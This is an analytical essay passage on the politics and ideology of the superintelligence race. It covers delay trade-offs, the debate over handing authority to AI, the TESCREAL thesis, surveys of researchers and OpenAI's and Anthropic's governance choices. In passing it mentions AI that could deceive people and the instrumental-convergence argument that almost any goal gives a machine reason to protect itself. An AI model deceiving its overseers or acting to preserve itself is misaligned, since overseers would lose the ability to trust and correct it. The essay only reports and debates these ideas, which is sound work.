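A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, published a plan with four co-authors to slow the race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A ten-year delay would lose up to 600 million lives, so if only people alive today count, it would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. If the risk is one in ten, as Toby Ord estimated,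 the delay would have to remove three quarters of it. If a trillion future lives count, a cut of 0.06 percentage points would be enough. The actual loss would be smaller in both cases, because slower development would still deliver some of the benefits along the way.

Delay could also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up. Counting future lives would then make waiting look much worse. With a trillion lives at stake, the 60 million deaths hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether waiting makes AI safer or more dangerous. To settle that, longtermists and their opponents need evidence about safety research and about whether governments can enforce a pause.

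### Who decides?

The calculation also treats a certain loss of 60 million lives as equal to a 0.75 per cent chance of losing everyone. A person might accept that gamble for themselves but not want a company to take it for them. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

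The companies have partly conceded the principle. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that the whole field might need to slow down. Neither document gives anyone outside the company the power to judge whether OpenAI has met these conditions. A public statement in October 2025 went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until it had broad scientific support and "strong public buy-in", but did not specify how to measure either.

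In November 2026 the industry argued about a different transfer of power, from people to AI. Mills, a reporter for Axios, wrote on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and that the same could apply to curing diseases or preventing disasters. Her account of their views relies on unnamed sources.

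She also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research laboratories and giving orders to the humans in them. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

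Rival executives had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, in which a single ruler may decide faster than a parliament, but speed does not justify giving up self-government. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that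 the outlet stood by its report and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

He also complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The complaint has some force, because all these companies sell agents that do more and more work without supervision. But everyone involved had commercial reasons to speak. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash.

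The report and the denial are compatible. Mills described what some employees believe and quoted Amodei on particular fields, while Amodei denied holding a general view that appears in none of those quotations. The Axios headline's phrase "surrendering human free will" goes well beyond the remarks in the article, because a person who lets a car drive still chooses where to go, and an elected government still writes the traffic laws.

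His distinction is harder to apply to some of his own examples. An AI that runs a laboratory and gives people orders is doing more than a task, although it does not govern a country. The same is true of the possible economy he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where AI systems share out resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Small delegations can also add up. If AI systems decided who got loans, medical treatment and research money, elected officials might keep their formal authority but no longer understand what they were in charge of. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics. Whether people can understand a decision, overrule it and take the power back is a better test than the size of the task.

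Some of those who build AI doubt that people will get to choose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against this attitude in a Harvard lecture, which he published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and presented as his own opinion, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that insiders agree about the handover because they think it is inevitable rather than good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company. The man did not want an AI to rule humanity, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he preferred AI rule to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

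He still assumes, as Kurzweil does, that nobody can stop the process, but he no longer shares Kurzweil's optimism. That assumption is hard to reconcile with events that same month, when Anthropic postponed training its next model and OpenAI proposed a cap on superintelligence. Voters can refuse a handover if governments can enforce such a cap; otherwise, rules about who should decide will have little effect.

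## One family of beliefs or several?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think that most of the people who argue about AI's future belong to a single movement, even though these people disagree over AI's goals, its dangers and who should control it. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harm AI systems do, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who now opposes longtermism. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they treat as one bundle, and the online journal *First Monday* published their paper about it in April 2024. If they are right, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen agree on much more than their quarrel over whether to ban superintelligence or hurry towards it suggests.

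### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres explained the acronym to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared.

| Ideology | Central idea | Connection to the others, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome biological limits | The "backbone" of the bundle |
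| Extropianism | The same, through perpetual progress and free markets | The first organised transhumanist movement, now mostly defunct |
| Singularitarianism | Bring about a good singularity | A variation on transhumanism |
| Cosmism | Merge with machines, copy minds into computers and settle space | A variation on transhumanism |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason better | Transhumanists started it |
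| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do the most good | Rationalist methods applied to ethics |
| Longtermism | Make the far future go well | Grew out of effective altruism |

Cosmism here means the modern version that Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).

Gebru and Torres group the seven partly because the same people helped create several of them. Yudkowsky was active among the extropians, co-founded the Singularity Institute and started the rationalist community. Nick Bostrom also wrote for the extropians' mailing list, defended transhumanism and developed some of the main arguments for longtermism. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which neighbouring towns grow until nobody can see a border between them.

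The ideologies also share a picture of the future. In the good version, AGI makes people immortal or replaces them with something better, and their descendants fill the universe. In the bad version, AGI kills everyone. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they regard the two versions as "two sides of the same coin". People who fear extinction by AGI usually do so because it would prevent the future they want.

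Torres finds shared values behind this picture. In the ZNetwork interview *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, they say the movement treats people as a means of producing value, a quantity to maximise across the universe. That description fits Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost to any delay in settling the stars, but it fits other longtermists less well. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"* concedes that Bostrom has unusual ethical views, but says later philosophers restated longtermism so that it no longer depends on those views. The description hardly fits Andreessen, who wants growth for the sake of people.

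As Jaiswal explains, Gebru and Torres think these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people involved may not notice how close they are to the ideologies. Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs.

### The argument from eugenics

The most serious part of the thesis concerns the bundle's origins. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, much of the motive for building AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

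Eugenics was the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. It began with the English scientist Francis Galton, who drew on the work of his cousin Charles Darwin. "Positive" eugenicists encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, while "negative" eugenicists tried to stop the supposedly unfit from having any. According to an article from the University of Fribourg, California sterilised more than 20,000 people it had judged "feeble minded", and repealed its law only in 1979.

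Gebru and Torres use the word "eugenics" more broadly. They describe a second wave that began in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within one generation instead of over many. Its supporters usually want individuals or parents to choose, which is why philosophers call it "liberal eugenics". Under this definition, transhumanism is almost automatically a form of eugenics, since transhumanists want to improve human beings. The definition doesn't settle whether transhumanism shares whatever made the older kind wrong.

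Julian Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics. The biologist gave transhumanism its name in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. At a 1962 symposium he said that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that human heredity was getting worse, and called for new reproductive techniques to reverse the trend. He was a eugenicist and a transhumanist at the same time, and both views came from his hope that people would take charge of their own evolution.

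It is less clear that Huxley passed these beliefs on together. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* names a different influence on Max More and other modern transhumanists, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later called himself FM-2030. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists claim descent from humanism and the Enlightenment. That claim needs checking too, because people like to choose flattering ancestors. Bostrom did include Huxley in a 2005 history of transhumanism, but the movement was by then more than fifteen years old, so his inclusion doesn't show that its ideas came from him.

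Torres also quotes later writers who sound like eugenicists. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom considered whether talented people were having so few children that humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". The passage echoes Huxley, but Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that other technologies would overtake evolution before it had time to matter. An email he sent to the extropian list in the 1990s is much harder to excuse. In it, he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence.

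Such statements are good evidence about the people who made them, and they matter because Bostrom is prominent. But they don't reliably show how common the attitude is, because a collection of offensive quotations leaves out everyone who never wrote anything similar.

The step from transhumanism to AGI is weaker still. Alan Turing and I. J. Good were discussing machines more intelligent than people decades before transhumanists organised, and neither argued from heredity. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls TESCREAL "highly polemical" and says it ignores the strands of AI's history that don't fit. Transhumanists did help to bring AGI back. Most of the field had given up on general intelligence by the 1990s, and the people who revived the goal, such as Goertzel and Shane Legg, moved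 in transhumanist circles. Gebru and Torres could point to this in reply, but it doesn't show that transhumanists wanted AGI for eugenic reasons.

One connection is the definition of intelligence. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 Microsoft paper on GPT-4, took its definition from a statement that 52 scholars signed in 1994 to defend IQ research, during the controversy over the claims about race in *The Bell Curve*. The definition includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and does not mention heredity. A researcher can measure those abilities in a machine without accepting the rest of the statement. But the source is a reason to ask whether a single scale of intelligence leaves out abilities that its inventors did not value.

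### What an origin can show

Showing where a belief came from is not enough to refute it. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem about natural selection the founders of e/acc rely on, was a committed eugenicist. He also developed many of the statistical methods that doctors use to test drugs, and those methods work whatever he believed. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and his views are likewise no reason to oppose nature reserves.

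A belief's origin matters if people have no other reason to hold it. Someone who ranked human groups by intelligence only because Galton's followers did so would lose that reason on learning how badly those followers had handled their evidence. Critics can also use a belief's origin to decide which assumptions to look for in the modern version, but they need other evidence to show that those assumptions are still there.

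To find out, a critic has to compare what eugenicists did wrong with what transhumanists propose. Eugenicists forced people to be sterilised, relied on false claims about race and heredity, and treated some lives as worth less than others. An adult who chooses a brain implant does none of these things. Selecting embryos for intelligence raises harder questions, because many free choices could together express contempt for disabled people and widen the gap between rich and poor. *Noticing the Skulls, Longtermism Edition* calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but accepts that some of the movement's proposals could worsen inequality. The comparison hardly applies to an effective altruist who buys malaria nets. It is strongest for people who would accept human extinction if superior minds took our place, because they rank kinds of beings and would let the lower kind disappear.

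The strength of some of the paper's arguments does not depend on this history, including Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can test a system with a specific use, such as finding tumours in scans, against examples of that use. Nobody can fully test a system meant for every purpose, because nobody can list everything it might do. They also argue that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm their products already cause.

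### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, accepts part of the TESCREAL thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but Brennan notes that they can have this argument only because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties have in common, such as support for elections and the right to criticise rulers, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand their quarrels. The term "TESCREAL" can help confused outsiders in the same way.

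The comparison also shows the limits of the label, since knowing that someone accepts liberal democracy doesn't tell you how they will vote. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven, and adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these beliefs.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the thesis from the left in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), when Sennesh was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of Silicon Valley's elite, but argue that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing, which the acronym leaves out, and that condemning them all discourages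 the left from thinking about the future.

They are right about the history. The scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two of the boldest British writers on artificial wombs, space colonies and mechanical bodies in the 1920s, both became Marxists. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he is also defending his own position. The charge of conspiracy theory is less fair, because a conspiracy requires secret planning, and Gebru and Torres mostly cite friendships, jobs and donations that are on the public record.

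Torres has answered some of these objections by changing the definition. The 2023 article defines a TESCREAList both as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies, which could include a critic who once worked for an effective altruist charity. Torres later said that a TESCREAList has to want posthumans to exist, whether as transformed people or as machines that replace us, and that some effective altruists therefore do not count. This definition is much clearer, but it makes TESCREALists share a vision of the future by definition, so their agreement is no longer a discovery about Silicon Valley. We would still need to find out how many people fit the definition.

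Torres thinks that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley holds all seven ideologies, because each belief makes the next one likely. A transhumanist there probably believes in the singularity, someone who believes in the singularity probably expects minds to spread through space, and so on. But the conclusion can be false even if each step is true. If 80 per cent of the remaining people accepted the next idea at each of the six steps, only 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of transhumanists would accept all seven. The beliefs of the leaders whom Gebru and Torres discuss don't settle the matter either, because people who helped to found several movements are unusually likely to believe in several.

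In 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that the split between those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up is a family dispute. Such disputes "can be vicious", they said, but the members "share most everything else". In Torres's view, Yudkowsky and the founders of e/acc both want advanced minds to settle the galaxy and differ mainly about when to build them. Torres has also suggested imagining a map of ideologies on a wall, where the seven look separate up close but form a single cluster, far from the critics, when seen from across the room.

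Whether to treat these beliefs as one family or several depends on the question. Someone who opposes any posthuman future can reasonably group them together. A legislator voting on a ban can't, because Yudkowsky would support it and Andreessen would oppose it. The two camps also disagree about more than timing. The founders of e/acc have no particular loyalty to human beings, while Yudkowsky thinks a universe full of intelligence could still be worthless if that intelligence valued nothing that people care about.

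Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. That is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier list of premises that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. Either Andreessen expects something stranger than the internet or the common ground is smaller than Brennan first thought. But Brennan conceded that some of the hostility comes from closeness, since "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". They also described parties at which half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Those guests belong to one social world but disagree about what it should do.

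### Other ways of dividing them

Gebru and Torres sort people mainly by their hopes and the origins of their ideas, whereas Fisher and Severini sort them by what they predict. Fisher and Severini's "transformationalists" think AGI is on the way and will remake society, while their "skeptics" doubt that AI can live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
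|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman in 2021, Suleyman) | It is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts of technology are meaningless or not worth making (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Such forecasts make sense, but growth will level off (Modis) |

*Fisher and Severini's two camps, with their own examples.*

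They trace the division to three questions, which a person could answer without knowing anything about extropians or eugenics: whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles it meets.

This scheme also puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen on the same side without implying that they share an intellectual ancestor or an ideal. It has the advantage of leaving out effective altruists who have no view about AI. But it is hard to apply to people who think AI will be transformative but slow, such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. People also change their views, as Altman did when he called the AI revolution unstoppable in 2021 and asked for limits on it in 2026.

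The science journalist Adam Becker groups these ideas by what they do for believers. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which turns every problem into a technical one, promises the technology industry endless growth and lets its followers feel they can escape ordinary limits. Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* quotes him on the last of these: "Hasten the Singularity, and you can ignore death itself." He argues that longtermism similarly lets people ignore conventional morality, and that plans for space let them ignore scarcity.

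Because Becker's grouping doesn't require the beliefs to share an origin, it can easily include Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who wants millions of people to live in space but has little connection to most of the seven ideologies. It fits Yudkowsky less well, although Becker begins with him, as Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of the book. Yudkowsky once hoped for immortality and mansions with robotic servants for everyone, but he now expects to die with everybody else unless governments act, a belief few people would choose for comfort. A comforting belief may still be true, so Becker's account of why people find these ideas attractive has to follow an argument that they are wrong.

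### Is it a religion?

These beliefs can also be grouped together as a religion, as the word "salvation" suggests. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, compared the rivalry between AI companies to "the feuds of splinter sects", and Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, called the movement an "ape of Catholicism". Believers also make the charge against one another. After a man threw a firebomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed people who warn about AI, calling them preachers of an "apocalypse cult".

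Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian writers of apocalypses felt alienated from a corrupt world. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new, incorruptible bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, who regard the body as a limitation and expect minds to leave it for a better world inside machines. In their account, evolution and the growth of computing power guarantee this future, as God did for the ancient writers.

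Others have extended the list. Torres compares freezing the dead to resurrection. "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment that Yudkowsky deleted from his website LessWrong, includes a version of hell. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it.

Likenesses of this kind are common, but they are hard to interpret. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), the religion scholar Liz Bucar defines an "eschatology" as a set of beliefs about where things are headed and what that requires of people now. She says that everyone has one, including a socialist mayor who promises free buses and an official who wants to close the border. By that definition, having an eschatology makes AI leaders no more religious than any politician. Bucar's point is that their expectations shape how they develop AI behind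 closed doors, whether or not anyone calls those expectations a faith.

A prediction can also resemble an apocalypse and still be true. Warnings about nuclear war describe fire from the sky and the end of civilisation, and the missiles are real. A better test of whether someone holds a forecast as a faith is how they respond when the evidence goes against it. Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the date of the singularity for two decades and marked most of his own predictions correct, which looks somewhat like faith. Yudkowsky, however, reversed his view of whether to build superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project grades its forecasts and moves its dates both earlier and later. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, treats Elon Musk's remark that money won't matter in 2036 as a religious vision, because he sees no economic reason to expect it. It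 may well be a bad prediction, but unlike most prophecies, it has a date on which everyone can check it.

Historical descent is a separate question, which also involves Huxley. He was a friend of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought evolution was continuing through human thought. Teilhard expected minds to form a web around the Earth, which he called the noosphere, and finally to unite with God at an "Omega Point". Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who left evangelical Christianity and became fascinated by Kurzweil, argues that Huxley's transhumanism was a version of Teilhard's ideas without the religion. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book, though in it he said the two had followed parallel roads since they were young.

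This weakens the argument from eugenics. If transhumanism inherited its character from Huxley, it inherited it from a man who was both a friend of the Catholic mystic Teilhard and a president of the Eugenics Society. A critic who mentions only one of these influences is choosing the one that suits the criticism. It is also unclear whether either influence reached Kurzweil. His sixth epoch, in which the universe wakes up, closely resembles Teilhard's Omega Point, but Fisher and Severini, who cite O'Gieblyn's work, say only that a direct link between Teilhard and the singularitarians is possible.

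In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres traces another root to the Russian cosmists of the nineteenth century. Their founder, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means and settle other worlds to make room for them. He was an Orthodox Christian and regarded this as the work God had given to people. Goertzel took the name of his own philosophy from the cosmists, so that debt is clear. Other parallels are weaker. In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, Genovese compares Alexander Bogdanov, a cosmist who experimented with blood exchanges between comrades in the 1920s, with Ambrosia, an American company that charged between $8,000 and $12,000 for young people's blood. But Ambrosia pointed to experiments on mice, and could have got the idea from them without hearing of Bogdanov.

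The best evidence that these beliefs can replace a religion comes from people who used them that way. Torres grew up in an evangelical family, lost their faith and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and O'Gieblyn describes a similar path. Their accounts are convincing about their own lives, but other people, including the members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, hold transhumanist beliefs alongside their religion, not as a replacement for it.

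Believers mostly answer that the comparison to religion is harmless or wrong. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, Kurzweil said "Not yet." Brennan points out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and says that if working together for a better world counts as religion, "I'm all for religion." In Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects both salvation and damnation by AI. The title borrows a phrase from followers of the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who warned in the 1950s against trying to build heaven on Earth. This borrowing supports a reply in *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, which traces the attack on techno-utopians to twentieth-century Christian arguments about the millennium. Religious ancestry doesn't discredit an idea,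 and if it did, it would discredit this criticism too.

### Which links hold

The table grades the evidence for each link, from acknowledgment, the strongest kind, through contact to resemblance.

| Proposed link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism to longtermism | The same philosophers founded both and say how one led to the other | Acknowledged |
| Russian cosmists to Goertzel's cosmism | Goertzel took their name | Acknowledged |
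| Extropians to rationalists | Yudkowsky was active in both, but credits Vinge with the singularity | Contact |
| Singularitarians to effective altruism | Effective altruists began with poverty and took up AI after years of argument | Contact, after separate origins |
| Teilhard to Huxley | Friendship and an introduction that speaks of parallel roads | Contact |
| Huxley to modern transhumanism | The word, and Bostrom's later history | Acknowledged as a forerunner, not as the source |
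| Eugenics to the goal of AGI | An interest in measuring intelligence, and some of the same people | Mostly resemblance |
| Christian apocalypse to the singularity | A similar story, and the testimony of former believers | Mostly resemblance |

The links between the movements of the past thirty years are much stronger than their links to anything earlier. The bundle is therefore real as a recent social network, in which people read one another's work, took jobs in one another's organisations and often changed one another's minds. But the movements do not form a single line of descent. Effective altruism had its own origin, and so did e/acc, which Torres includes although the acronym has no letter for it. Members of the network share a subject and several premises, but membership alone does not show what any one of them wants done about AI.

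## Do these beliefs drive what the companies do?

The evidence best fits the explanation that believers founded the AI companies and competition has steered them since, although belief also helped to create the competition. Alternatively, the companies might pursue AGI because their leaders believe in it, or they might pursue it for profit and to beat their rivals, and use talk of a transformed future to justify themselves.

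*Sociotechnical Factors of Institutional Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), a Cambridge master's dissertation, distinguishes three economic motives for building AI: software is Silicon Valley's business, AI can replace paid workers, and a story about AI attracts investment, after which companies need new AI abilities to keep the story going. Any of these could keep a company building AI even if nobody there expected a singularity.

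| Situation | Belief drives the company | Profit and rivalry drive it | Believers founded it, competition steers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not yet make money | Believers work on AGI anyway | Hardly anyone works on AGI | Believers work on AGI anyway |
| Caution would cost the company its place among the leaders | It accepts the loss | It carries on | It carries on, but asks for rules that bind its rivals too |
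| The audience or the political climate changes | Its message stays the same | Its message changes | Its aim stays the same, but its tone and timetable change |

*What each explanation predicts.*

The early years suggest that profit isn't the whole explanation. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind when researchers who admitted to working on AGI still risked looking like cranks, and people who only wanted money had safer ways to make it.

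Later decisions are harder to interpret, because the choice that fits a company's beliefs is usually also the profitable one. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that there is no agreed definition of AGI, and that OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A company that built such a system for humanity's sake would also own an extremely valuable product. Decisions that required a company to give something up are therefore the most informative.

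### What executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) studies how AI executives write about technology. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. People who hold it tend to treat these problems as technical, look for a single fix, rank technology above other remedies, and have an almost religious faith in it.

Pérez-Urbina identified 19 leaders at the largest AI companies, the chip-maker Nvidia and venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample was 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven leaders who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The study excluded interviews and short posts, which left no eligible texts by Hassabis or Musk.

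The study labelled each sentence that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and each response to a worry about AI. Scores were calculated per thousand words, and central ideas, such as technology being the engine of progress, counted double. For example, a 2,000-word text with six sentences expressing central ideas and four putting efficiency first would score (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8. A text's "adherence" was its points for the doctrine minus its points against it.

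The average text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the leaders differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in its favour, while a 2023 speech by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts described an almost utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks but then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The other, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risks.

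The result for those thirteen texts depends partly on the scoring. Acknowledging a risk earns one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy earns two points for it. Some problems with machines do have technical solutions, but an engineer who describes a way AI could deceive people and proposes a test to detect it would score as a believer on balance, even if the test worked.

Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. Pichai argued for regulation in 2020 and against "stymying innovation" in 2025, by which time governments had shifted the same way. Altman went from moderate to extreme between July and September 2024. His worldview probably did not change in two months, but the first text was a newspaper article about democracy and authoritarianism, and the second was a post on his own website about prosperity. Such shifts suggest that leaders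 adapt their message to the occasion, though sincere people do this too.

Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not measure belief, and recommends comparing what leaders say with what their companies do. Leaders' silence is even harder to interpret than their statements. Eighteen of the 19 leaders did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which Pérez-Urbina takes as evidence that they disagreed with the safety movement. But leaders who feared AI might also have refused to sign because they expected rivals to ignore the pause.

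### What researchers believe

Executives need thousands of people to carry out their plans, and surveys suggest that many AI researchers share some of their expectations. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on question wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68 per cent still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

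Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and 38 per cent of those saw a risk that high. The share among everyone contacted would be about 6 per cent if none of the non-respondents agreed, and 91 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot give a precise figure for the whole field.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, so some may have changed their minds, but the answers show that the companies were not simply following a consensus among researchers when they made scaling their main strategy.

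Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested how well 111 AI experts knew the arguments about AI risk. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself. Most of those who agreed had therefore reached that view without learning one of the safety movement's main arguments, at least under that name.

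None of these surveys sampled the staff of the leading companies as a group, and none asked about merging with machines, so they do not support the claim that transhumanism is common among the people who build AI. The best recent evidence about the companies' staff is a July petition. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees, including Amodei, signed it to ask the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. These people chose to sign, so the number does not show what their colleagues think.

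### OpenAI's five days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

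It is not clear that the directors fired Altman over safety, though many people saw the firing as a fight between safety and profit. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that they had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the board several times, including about the company's safety procedures. If so, at least one of her reasons for distrusting him concerned safety.

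The employees' motives are also uncertain. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many of them would have lost a fortune if the company had collapsed. They may also have believed that Altman was the best person to build AGI safely. In their letter, they complained that the board had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". A director who thought OpenAI had become dangerous could sincerely hold that view, but the directors could not act on it once the staff and the main investor had turned against them.

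OpenAI's financial structure changed in a similar way. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. That limit would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, so it suggests the founders took AGI seriously. In 2025, when OpenAI needed far more capital, it removed the limits on returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board.

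### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to other work, including alignment.

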